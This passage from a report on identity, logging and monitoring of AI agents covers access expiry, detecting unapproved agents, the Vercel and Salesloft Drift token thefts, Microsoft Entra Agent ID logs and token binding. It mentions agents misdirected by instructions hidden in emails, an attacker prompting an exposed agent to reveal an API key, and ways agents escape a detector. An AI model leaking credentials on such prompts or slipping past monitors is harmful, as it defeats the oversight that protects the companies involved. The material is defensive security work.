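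A single inactivity timer for the whole identity also misses unused permissions on a busy agent. The support agent reads customer records all day, so its account never becomes inactive, even if it hasn't edited a record in months. If each permission had its own 30-day timer, the agent would lose the right to edit after 30 days without an edit but keep the right to read. Someone who then stole its token could use only the permissions the agent had used in the past 30 days.

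Seasonal work is the main difficulty. If the retailer uses an agent only to handle returns after Christmas, a 90-day rule would disable it in spring, and the staff would discover this in late December, at the busiest time of the year. A warning to the owner a week before the permission lapses and a quick way to restore it would help. The retailer could also set a longer period for that agent.

### Access that ends by default

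An access review usually leaves permissions in force unless somebody objects, so an agent with no owner tends to keep its access. With expiry by default, access ends on a set date unless somebody renews it, so the same agent loses its access when nobody answers the renewal notice.

Some rules already do this for temporary access. Open Security Architecture lists an addition to AC-2 that has systems automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set time. The card industry standard requires companies to enable vendors' remote accounts only when needed, and its guidance suggests a start and stop date for each vendor. If a vendor needs access around the clock, the council wants the company to document, justify and monitor that access and tie it to specific service reasons. An outside company that hosted the support agent and connected to the retailer's card systems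 would come close to being such a vendor.

Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that long-lived agents regularly justify their access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's October 2026 design principles as keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

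Expiring access suits an agent with a definite task. An agent that sets up a new employee could lose its access when the equipment has arrived and the HR entry is complete, with a final date in case the task never finishes. The support agent's work has no end point. If its grant expired every 30 days, the manager would have to approve it twelve times a year, and each renewal would be a small access review with the usual temptation to click "allow".

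### What periodic reviews still catch

Event triggers, timers and expiry dates only work if somebody set them up correctly. A developer may have created an agent before the company had expiry dates, or connected it through a service that sends no events. A periodic review starts from the full list of what exists in a system, so it can find access that the other methods never covered. The PCI Security Standards Council similarly says that reviewing people's access is another chance to find former employees' accounts that administrators missed, even though a separate rule requires revoking that access immediately.

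Reviews can also find access that is still used but no longer appropriate. If the support agent reads the salary spreadsheet every night while searching for product manuals, its permission to read the folder will never lapse from disuse, but a manager reviewing the list of folders might ask why a customer-service program can open that one.

Auditors will also keep asking for periodic access reviews. A company under the payment card industry standard has to show an assessor the documented results of its reviews, for system accounts as well as people. It can choose the interval for its agents, so it could review them every quarter and use the other methods in between. Administrators could also add the date of last use to each row of the export, so that a manager who has never heard of an agent can still see, for example, that it last edited a record in April.

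## Finding agents and recording what each one did

An access review covers only agents that appear in some system's list. A developer at the retailer could write an agent in an afternoon and run it on her laptop under her own login without telling anyone. The agent would not appear in any export, because she created no new account. Monitoring therefore has to start with finding agents, and then each log entry has to show which agent acted and for whom.

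### Agents that nobody approved

Companies use the term shadow IT for software that staff adopt without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents and argues that they could make the problem compound, because they can write scripts and set up automations that nobody approved. In the paper's model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially once agent-built tools create new ones faster than the company removes old ones. In its illustrative example, existing tools generate new ones equal to 10% of the total each month while the company removes 5%, so the total at least doubles about every 14 months. If the company removes 15% a month, the total levels off at ten per employee. Nobody has measured how fast such tools really multiply, so the model shows why finding them matters but can't predict what will happen at a particular company.

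Canale and Soulis sort agents into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for ordinary editors, programs that run a model locally, AI browsers, developer frameworks, home-made scripts, and supporting software such as the servers that give agents their tools. They describe six layers of evidence that an agent can leave on a Windows computer. On their test machine, they compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a short Python script they wrote to behave like one.

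| Layer of evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | a recognised program | only "python.exe" |
| Running processes | starts command shells | starts a command shell |
| Network | connected to Anthropic's addresses | connected to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation records | editor extension, package, launcher | none |
| Configuration | its own folders | none |
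| History | recent activity in its project folder | none |

A search for known products would find Claude Code in several places but miss the script, which can be detected only by its current activity.

### Why behaviour and identity have to go together

A detector could catch the script by looking for programs that hold a connection to an outside service while running commands, as agents do, but it would also flag plenty of ordinary software. If a developer takes an agent that calls a model every few seconds and points it at a public list of software packages instead, the result is an ordinary automation script with the same processes, connections and timing, which Canale and Soulis call the agent's behavioural twin. They write β(p) for everything observable about how program p behaves. If a detector f uses only β, and β(a) = β(b) for an agent a and its twin b, then f(a) = f(b), so the detector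 either misses the agent or falsely flags the twin.

The argument is trivially true of an agent and a script that behave identically, but it doesn't rule out better behavioural detectors. Models stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured this timing might separate many agents from ordinary scripts, but Canale and Soulis tested only simpler rules.

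Relying on identity alone fails differently. If a program connects to a model provider, it is using a model, but it might be a chat program that never does anything on the computer. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, therefore combines the two:

1. It lists the running processes and the outside addresses they are connected to.
2. It compares those addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for model services. Some providers reserve a range of addresses for their service. For others, the program has to use Windows' cache of recently looked-up names to work out which service an address belongs to.
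3. If a process is connected to a model service, it checks whether that process, or one it started, has launched a command shell or similar program. If so, it reports a probable agent.
4. It adds evidence from configuration files, installation records and history, which can reveal an agent that isn't running.
5. It shows the user a notice that the tool is unapproved, which the user has to acknowledge. It doesn't block anything.

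Canale and Soulis used 12 synthetic agents, which called real services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell. They ran these alongside nine ordinary workloads, including three behavioural twins and common developer tasks such as installing packages. They repeated everything five times on one laptop and counted a detection if it happened in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
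|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an outside connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an outside connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. Agent Detector got a perfect score, but the test favoured it, as its developers acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing some of the test cases, two agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and each scan came seconds after the agent started, when the evidence was fresh. With only 12 agents tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents it finds is 74% to 100%.

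In later experiments, Canale and Soulis scanned for an agent that opened and closed its connection every ten seconds and found it in 15 of 40 scans. Agents that kept one connection open to a provider without reserved addresses became unidentifiable within five minutes, because Windows had discarded the looked-up name. The program normally scans once an hour, so an always-on agent of this kind would have about a one-in-twelve chance of being scanned in its first five minutes, and later scans would miss it for as long as the connection lasted. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

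The previous sections treated agents as having no privacy to protect, but monitoring them can affect the privacy of the people whose laptops they run on. Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly record of active agents also shows when each employee works. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing such monitoring.

### Vercel and a tool it never bought

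Scanning laptops would not find the retailer's support agent, which runs on a server, or any agent that runs in another company's cloud. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, learned in April 2026 that a connection to an outside tool can do a lot of damage.

The tool was AI Office Suite, made by Context.ai, which let people use AI agents to write documents and act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee do this. The intrusion developed as follows:

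1. Around February 2026, password-stealing malware infected Context.ai, according to Trend Micro, a security company.
2. In March, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its cloud systems. It told one customer that it had identified as affected and closed the consumer product.
3. The intruder had probably already copied OAuth tokens belonging to some consumer users. One of these appears to have opened Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's mail and documents.
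4. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, as Vercel (2026) describes in its own bulletin. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems.
5. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and API keys. Customers had not marked these ones as sensitive, so Vercel's systems could turn them back into readable text.

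Someone using the name ShinyHunters then offered the stolen data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more after searching its logs more widely. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel, so a company in Vercel's position couldn't count on a warning from the tool's maker. The company's list of suppliers wouldn't have helped either, because Context.ai wasn't a supplier. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" rather than a gap in purchasing. Agent Detector would probably have found nothing, because the suite's agents ran in the cloud and the program ignores connections from browsers.

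An export of OAuth grants from Google Workspace would have included the application. Vercel published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could search for it, and said the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. An administrator can stop employees from approving applications that are not on an allowlist, which would have blocked this grant.

Grants are only part of the inventory, because employees also build agents inside the business software they already use. In November 2026 Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding AI use in companies, published figures from its customers' systems. The median organisation with any agents had seven, and the agents ran on 15 different platforms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*. Endpoint software doesn't detect these agents,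 and data that moves directly between two cloud services never crosses the company's network, so security staff have to check each platform's own list of agents.

### Registers and owners

Once staff have found an agent, they need to record it. A useful entry for the support agent would list its identity, the services it can reach, the grants it relies on, its host, and a person who can answer for it. Microsoft calls that person a sponsor, and its *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) describes sponsors as the way to establish who is responsible for an agent. A group can also be a sponsor, which avoids relying on one person but may leave no specific person to call during an overnight incident.

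Registers go out of date when people leave. Microsoft offers automatic workflows that transfer an agent's sponsorship when its sponsor changes roles or leaves the company. This helps prevent ownerless, dormant agents, which access reviews often miss, although a new sponsor who is unfamiliar with the agent may not be able to help much.

Microsoft separates sponsors from owners. Owners can change an agent's technical set-up, so Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary warns that an attacker who takes over an owner's account can tamper with the agent, regardless of the account's other permissions. The retailer might therefore make the support manager the sponsor and limit ownership to a small technical team.

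### The same action under three identities

Suppose the support agent merges the records of the father and son with the same name at 3:12 in the morning. The log entry depends on whose identity the agent uses. In a user-level design, the agent uses the manager's identity:

```
03:12:07  user: support.manager
          action: merge customers 20417 and 20418
          address: 203.0.113.20
```

When an agent uses a person's account, the log entry carries that person's name. If a manager denies making a change logged under her name, the only evidence in her favour is that the address in the entry belongs to a data centre. An investigator still could not tell whether the agent made the change or an intruder did, using her token from the same cloud provider.

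Nudge Security found that agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set them up. It told its customers that "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". The company profits from this concern, but its claim follows from how the tokens work. The log can also name someone who was not involved. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents that anyone in a company can start but that access other services as the person who built them. If a warehouse worker asked such an agent to merge the records, the log would name the developer.

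In an agent-level design, the support agent has an identity of its own:

```
03:12:07  user: support-agent
          action: merge customers 20417 and 20418
          address: 203.0.113.20
```

This clears the manager, and staff can now search for everything the agent did that night. They still can't tell which customer's email led to the merge. If the agent spends four calls on each email, it handles 30 an hour, and it may work on several at once. Comparing the times of the emails with the time of the merge would, at best, narrow the search to a few emails.

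In a task-level design, the agent receives a separate short-lived identity for each email:

```
03:12:07  user: support-agent   for: support.manager
          task: email-88213     expires: 03:20:00
          action: merge customers 20417 and 20418
          address: 203.0.113.20
```

An investigator can now open email 88213. If a customer had complained about receiving every message twice, the agent overreached, but if the email contained a hidden instruction to merge the records, an outsider misdirected the agent. The investigator can also find every other call made for that email. A thief who copied the token would lose access at 3:20.

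But the task number is only as reliable as the software that assigned it. An agent with a memory might read a planted instruction in one email and act on it while answering another, so an investigator using the log would trace the action to an innocent customer. The design also creates 720 identities a day for this one agent, too many for anyone to approve by hand, so its access would have to come from a standing rule about what each task may do.

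### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The entry above names both the manager and the agent. The authorization server can put both names in the access token too. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines how a program swaps one token for another and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. With impersonation, the new token names only the manager, so the service receiving it can't tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the manager.

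To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorization server the manager's token and a second token that proves its own identity. If the server allows the agent to act for her, it returns a new token with her as the subject ("sub") and the agent as the actor ("act"). The customer database can then log both.

The chain grows when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the support agent asks the invoice agent to check a supplier's bill. The invoice agent exchanges the token it received for a new one and presents that to the accounting system:

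```
{ "sub": "support.manager",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } } }
```

The outermost actor is making the request, and each actor nested inside it acted earlier. The accounting system can therefore identify the invoice agent as the current actor, the support agent as the previous one, and the manager as the person whose authority they are using.

That chain is easy to lose. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard treats earlier actors as information only and has no rules for preserving or checking the path across several exchanges. If the authorization server omits the inner entry, the accounting log shows only the manager and the invoice agent, so an investigator has no reason to look at the support agent. The entry can also be lost when the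 next service belongs to another company with its own authorization server.

The proposal describes two ways to keep the chain of actors intact. The authorization server can vouch for the chain on its own, or each agent can also sign its own step so that a later participant can detect changes to the history. The proposal also adds an identifier that stays the same for a whole workflow, which would let an investigator collect the records of one task across several services. Because a company may not want every supplier to see its internal agents' names, the server can hide some or all of the earlier actors from the next service while keeping the full record itself.

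Even an intact chain has gaps. If the support agent hands the same job to two other agents, each token shows only one branch, and Prasad and colleagues leave investigators to reconstruct the rest from the server's records. An instruction planted in an email doesn't appear in the chain either, because the outsider who wrote it never held a token. The chain shows whose authority an agent used, but the manager may have given that authority 14 months earlier.

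These proposals are still drafts. The version Prasad and colleagues published in June 2026 expires on 17 December unless they replace it. In a separate draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is an agent or some other program. Auth0, which sells login software, has already adopted that draft's labels for types of actor, so companies can use part of the scheme before there is a standard.

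### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, now offers agents their own identities. An administrator or software vendor first creates a blueprint, a template from which identities are created for agents with a common purpose. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials and relies on its blueprint to obtain tokens. A thief who steals the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any agent created from it, and the logs would attribute the thief's actions to that agent.

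Microsoft's logs label Agent ID identities as agents, and administrators can filter sign-ins by "Is Agent". The audit log records the creation of an agent identity as an "Add service principal" event (a service principal is an application's identity within one organisation). Staff could use those events to check that each new agent reaches the register, but this check would miss agents built without Agent ID.

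An agent's tokens and logs depend on how it works. Microsoft documents three token arrangements, and Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* shows where each kind of sign-in appears.

| How the agent works | Subject of the token | Log that holds the sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | the user | users' non-interactive sign-ins |
| On its own | the agent | service principals' sign-ins |
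| Through its own user account | the agent's user account | users' non-interactive sign-ins |

The token always identifies the agent as the actor. When the agent works for a user, it can do only what both its own permissions and the user's role allow.

Graeber staged one suspicious event for each arrangement in May 2026 and investigated the resulting logs. In the first, an agent working on its own added a new password to the blueprint of a different, production agent, which could have given an attacker lasting access. The audit log recorded the change but labelled the agent "notAgentic" and omitted its network address. He had to use the agent's identifier and the time to find the matching request in a second log, then check a third to confirm that the caller was an agent. The entries in the first two logs were 59 seconds apart. The support agent, which makes a call every 30 seconds, would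 have made about two other calls in that time, so matching by time could easily pick the wrong call.

Graeber thought the label was wrong because the product was still in preview. Microsoft now describes the product as generally available, and its documentation tells administrators to check that same field. A company could repeat his test before relying on the field.

In the second test, an agent with its own user account posted a suspicious link in Teams, Microsoft's chat service. People reading the chat could see that an agent had sent the link, but the log entry looked like one for a person's message. Graeber had to match it to the sign-in log to identify the account as an agent's. In the third test, an agent emailed an outside company on behalf of a user, with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail log listed both the agent and the user but recorded the IP address of a Microsoft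 server. Graeber found the sender's real IP address in the log of requests to Microsoft's API.

That email's sign-in record also showed the second factor as satisfied, because the user had completed it in an earlier login. The entry was therefore not proof that someone had just approved the email.

The last two investigations were easier than the first because the logs shared a token identifier. Graeber created the few events in his examples himself, so the examples show what the records contain but not how quickly staff could find the right records among the thousands that a busy agent generates.

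### Program, employee or something else

People disagree about which existing kind of identity an agent resembles most, and the answer affects how companies monitor it.

A company that treats an agent as one more non-human identity can add it to its inventory of service accounts, replace its keys regularly, and raise an alert whenever it does something outside a short list of expected actions. Microsoft partly follows this view by building agent identities as a special type of service principal. The approach suits the invoice agent, which does almost the same thing for every bill. For the support agent, a short list would raise false alarms whenever a customer asked for something unusual, and a list broad enough to avoid them could also let a misdirected agent go unnoticed.

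Agents are compared to employees because they can choose their own actions. They may also have a mailbox, a chat account and a person responsible for them. Microsoft advertises Agent ID as a way to protect agents with the infrastructure companies already use for their workforce. An agent treated like an employee would get an induction, a manager, and a removal procedure when its job ends, and monitoring would look for changes in its habits. These are sensible ways to assign responsibility, but controls that depend on a person logging in fail, as described earlier, and a manager can't supervise thousands of agents as she would a team. Microsoft compares agents to a school of fish and recommends automated governance.

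Graeber argues for a separate category for agents. He expects their normal behaviour to differ from that of both people and ordinary programs, so security staff would need to give them their own baseline. Staff could also write rules that combine an agent's identity with that of the person it acts for, such as one that flags an agent acting for an employee who is on leave. However, they would have to maintain another set of rules, and every log would have to label agents correctly.

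Microsoft's product mixes all three views. An agent can appear as a service principal in one log and as a user in another, with an extra label marking it as an agent. For an investigator, the category matters less than whether each entry includes the agent, the person it acts for and the task. But a company that relies on the label to find its agents can miss them when the label is wrong. For example, a search for agents in Graeber's first audit log would not have returned the agent that added the password.

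## Checking who is using a token, and from where

A log entry can name the agent, the manager it acts for and the task, and still be wrong about who made the call. These details come from the token, so calls made by a thief with a copied token are logged with the same details. To catch this, a service has to check something the thief probably doesn't have, such as the agent's network address or a private key. In August 2025, the same thief targeted two companies with tokens stolen from an AI chat agent, and only one of the companies had such a check.

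### Cloudflare and Okta

The agent was Drift, which chats with visitors to a company's website. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach each customer's Salesforce system, where companies keep records of their own customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens.

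Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. They found that the thief searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that more than 700 Drift customers were targets.

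Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, had connected Drift to the Salesforce system that holds its customer support cases. Cloudflare (2025) later reconstructed the thief's actions from its logs:

| Time in August (UTC) | What the thief did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14:08 | logged in from an Amazon Web Services address |
| 12th, 22:14:09 | listed every type of record in the system |
| 13th, 19:33 | looked up how support cases are structured, then ran a broad query on them |
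| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, checked the limits on API use |
| 16th, 19:28 | counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:23 | logged in from a new address, at the hosting company DigitalOcean |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | copied the text of the support cases in a bulk export |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | deleted the export job to hide it |

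The bulk export took 3 minutes 22 seconds. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't know it was affected until Salesforce and Salesloft warned it on 23 August, six days after the export.

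The thief also tried a Drift token on Okta, which sells login software. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because it came from an address outside the range Okta allowed. Okta later matched the attempts to addresses Google had published. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that his staff had found a "short burst of attempts". He suspects one script tried all the companies at once. Cloudflare's timeline has pauses of hours, and one of more than two days, which looks more like a person exploring, though a script could have made the first contact.

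Okta's staff found the refused attempts only when they searched their logs after hearing about the Drift thefts. The block worked without anyone watching, but the refusals were early evidence that somebody had stolen the token. If the refusals had triggered an alert, Okta might have been able to warn Salesloft.

### What stood out at Cloudflare

Four kinds of event in Cloudflare's timeline could have triggered an alert.

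The earliest sign was a new address. A rule that checked only the hosting company might have missed it, because Drift also ran on Amazon Web Services. A rule based on Drift's own addresses would have flagged the first login, 21 hours before the thief began taking case data and four and a half days before the bulk export. Cloudflare also had an earlier clue from 9 August, when someone using the same address tried and failed to check a Cloudflare API token against Cloudflare's own service. If staff had compared the two sets of logs, they could have treated the address as suspicious when it appeared in Salesforce three days later.

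New client programs were another sign. A request usually includes the name of the program that sent it, and the names Cloudflare associates with the thief include "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and those of general-purpose Python tools. An unfamiliar name is worth an alert, but senders can write any name, so a familiar one doesn't prove that a request is legitimate.

The thief also listed all objects, which is Salesforce's term for types of record such as accounts, contacts and cases. A chat agent that helps visitors contact the company has little reason to list them. Its developers might have done so while setting up the connection, so a monitor could ignore such requests for the first few days and raise an alert on any that come later.

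The bulk export was the most obvious warning, but it came too late, because staff would have had only 202 seconds to respond, on a Sunday. An alert at that stage helps only if the service also holds the export until somebody approves it. Cloudflare believes the thief had checked the API limits to stay below them and avoid detection, so an alarm set at those limits might not have gone off.

### Network allowlists

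The support agent calls from only one or two servers, so a network allowlist suits it well. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) explains how to set one up, and the service then checks every call:

1. The company that hosts the agent declares the addresses it will call from. Drift had done this before the thefts.
2. An administrator of the service enters those addresses in the settings for that one application.
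3. The service compares the source address of every call with the list.
4. If the address isn't on the list, the service refuses the call, even if the token is valid, and records the refusal.

Bradbury says this can take days or weeks of testing, and many services don't support it. Okta also routed its own employees through a private network so that their addresses would be predictable. These measures worked again when thieves took tokens from Gainsight, another supplier, from late October 2025, and failed to get into Okta's data.

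The service also has to check the address a request originally came from. Many services sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests and forwards them with a header giving the sender's address. The IETF warns in its 2025 security recommendations for OAuth that if the proxy passes on a header the attacker wrote, the attacker can claim an allowed address. The proxy must remove any such headers from incoming requests.

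An allowlist accepts any call from a listed address. The Drift thief had been inside Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services. If the thief had sent the calls from there, they might well have come from an address that Drift had declared, and Okta's check would then have let them through.

### Short lifetimes

A service can also limit how long a stolen token works. If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average, nearly nine times as long as the bulk export at Cloudflare took.

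Elastic, a security software company, examined 27 cases in which malware stole credentials and found that attackers logged in eight minutes after infection on average, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*. Those cases didn't involve agents' tokens, but the figure gives a rough idea of how long a thief takes to start using a stolen token. The table below shows the chance that a stolen access token lasts long enough for a 202-second export, with and without an eight-minute delay. The last column shows how often the retailer's support agent would have to renew its tokens for three services.

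| Token lifetime | Average time left | Export succeeds at once | Export succeeds after 8 minutes | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99% | 98% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 94% | 81% | 72 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 78% | 24% | 288 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33% | 0% | 864 |

Five-minute tokens would help a great deal, and a program can easily renew them 864 times a day. But the authorization server would have to be very reliable, because an outage of more than five minutes would stop the agent.

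None of this limits a thief who has the refresh token and whatever secret the server requires with it. The activity at Cloudflare came in seven bursts, each more than an hour after the last. A one-hour access token would have expired after the first burst, so the thief must have had a longer-lasting credential. A stolen refresh token can last until somebody revokes it. Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July, but its token was still active in August. Zscaler had planned to retire the token by the end of that month, but the thief used it first. Salesforce first alerted Zscaler a week after the theft.

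An API key that never changes carries a similar risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had one stolen when an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

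### Replacing the refresh token at every renewal

With refresh token rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and invalidates the old one, but keeps a record of it. If anyone presents the old token again, the reuse shows that two parties have had it. Checking for this is called reuse detection.

Suppose the support agent renews its mail token every hour on the hour, and a thief copies the refresh token and the client secret at 10:20. What happens next depends on who renews first:

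- If the thief renews at 10:30, the server gives the thief a new access token and a new refresh token. At 11:00 the agent presents the old refresh token, and the server detects the reuse.
- If the thief waits, the agent renews normally at 11:00. When the thief presents the old token at 11:05, the server refuses it and detects the reuse.

The server can't determine which party is the thief, so in both cases it revokes the newest refresh token. The agent then needs a new grant, so if this happens at 3 a.m., customers get no answers until the manager arrives and clicks "allow" again. In the first case, the thief's access token may also work until 11:30 unless the server cancels it too. Rotation ends a theft within hours instead of months, but the thief still has time for a three-minute export.

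Reuse detection is one of the few controls that work better for an always-on agent than for a person. The support agent renews its token every hour, so a thief who also renews that token is detected within an hour. If an agent is no longer in use and has stopped renewing its token, the thief's renewals go undetected. For example, if Drift's software had stopped renewing Zscaler's token after July, reuse detection would never have been triggered.

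The IETF requires programs that can't authenticate themselves to use either refresh token rotation or bound refresh tokens. Programs with a client secret, such as the support agent, are exempt because a thief would have to steal the secret as well as the token.

### Tokens that need a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning it works for anyone who presents it. The IETF has two standards for bound tokens, which also require the presenter to hold a particular private key.

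The older one uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity, with a certificate. In mutual TLS the client has a certificate too. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, describe how to tie a token to it:

1. The support agent connects to the authorization server with its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
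2. The authorization server issues an access token and ties it to a hash of the certificate, which serves as a fingerprint. It can write the hash into the token itself.
3. The agent connects to the customer database with the same certificate.
4. The database compares the certificate's hash with the one for the token. If they differ, it must refuse the request with the error "invalid_token".

The other standard, DPoP, is the subject of Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. It doesn't depend on the encrypted connection. Instead, the agent signs a small proof for every request. When the support agent merges two customer records, the signed content might look like this:

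```
{ "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://customers.example/merge",
  "iat": 1791083527,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWB..." }
```

The agent signs a unique identifier, the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, and a hash of the access token, then attaches its public key. The database checks the signature and confirms that the signed fields match the request it received and that the token is bound to that public key. If the token is bound to a different key, the database refuses the request with the message "Invalid DPoP key binding".

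A thief who captures a proof along with its token can't use the proof at another URL, and can use it at the same URL only briefly. The database should accept each proof for no more than seconds or minutes, and can reject a proof whose identifier it has already seen. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which in this case identifies the two customers, so DPoP still relies on TLS to stop anyone from changing the body.

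Mutual TLS and DPoP both need support from the service. With mutual TLS, the database has to request a certificate before it receives the token, so its operators have to decide in advance which connections require one. With DPoP, a service that hasn't implemented the standard would probably accept the bound token as an ordinary one, so the binding would provide no protection.

The DPoP standard doesn't bind refresh tokens to the DPoP key if the program has its own client credentials, because the server already checks those. If the agent's credential is a client secret in a settings file, a thief who copies it along with the refresh token can create a new key and request access tokens bound to that key. The retailer can prevent this by having the agent authenticate with a private key instead of a secret.

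Bradbury argues that DPoP could have prevented the Drift thefts. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but the argument is sound if the thief got only the tokens. If Drift had stored the private keys in the same place, the thief could have taken both, unless the keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but never releases it. An intruder on the agent's server could still get the module to sign requests while the agent was online, but not after losing access to the server.

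### Identity without a stored secret

A private key in a file is easier to steal than one in hardware, and somebody has to put it there. SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs an identity without installing a secret alongside them, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process. For the support agent it would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers the agent on a central SPIRE server. The entry contains a name, such as spiffe://retailer.example/support-agent, and conditions, such as which machine the program runs on and under which user account.
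2. A SPIRE helper program on the agent's machine proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document from Amazon, and the SPIRE server checks this with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the entries for that machine.
4. The support agent asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the conditions in the entry.
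6. If they match, the helper gives the agent a private key and a short-lived certificate, which SPIRE replaces automatically before they expire.

The agent can use the certificate for mutual TLS, so the retailer can combine SPIRE with bound tokens. SPIFFE identity documents can also be tokens, but SPIFFE recommends certificates because an attacker can replay a token. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* notes that someone who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent only until the key expires.

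SPIFFE assumes that programs on the same machine can't steal each other's credentials, which may not hold when one of them is an AI agent that can run commands. If the entry identifies the support agent only by its user account, any command the agent launches runs under that account and can request the same identity. A more detailed entry would help, for example one that also specifies the program's location on disk. The retailer's own database could accept these certificates fairly easily, but an outside mail provider would have to agree to trust the retailer's SPIRE server.

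### Why a mismatch is a strong signal

Each of these mechanisms gives security staff a different alert:

| Mechanism | Event behind the alert | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist | a valid token arrives from an unlisted address | the host moved the agent and nobody updated the list |
| Short lifetime | someone presents an expired token | the agent renewed late |
| Rotation | someone presents a refresh token that the server has already replaced | the agent never received the new token, or two copies share one |
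| Bound token | a valid token arrives with the wrong key | the agent restarted with a new key and kept its old token |
| SPIRE | a program that matches no entry asks for an identity | a developer installed a new version in a different place |

Expired tokens are weak evidence of misuse, since agents routinely present them. The other events are rare in normal operation, and when the cause is harmless, engineers can usually trace it to a change someone made that day.

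Unusual volume is much harder to interpret because the support agent's workload varies for ordinary reasons, such as a product recall that might triple a morning's emails. Suppose the retailer flags the busiest 1% of hours, which produces about 88 alerts a year, while its allowlist produces four false alerts a year because of forgotten updates. If there is one theft a year and both rules catch it, about one in 89 volume alerts is real, compared with one in five allowlist alerts. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most realistic assumptions.

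A thief can avoid a volume alert by copying data slowly, but a thief without the key fails on the first call. The service can also safely refuse mismatched calls automatically, whereas refusing every call above a certain volume would cut off customers on the busiest day of the year.

These alerts often start at another company. The mail provider sees the mismatch, and the retailer finds out only if the provider shares its logs. Okta therefore requires its important suppliers to support detailed logging and alerting. It also notes that unusual access is much easier to detect when a program connects from a stable network location.

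### Issuing credentials for each task

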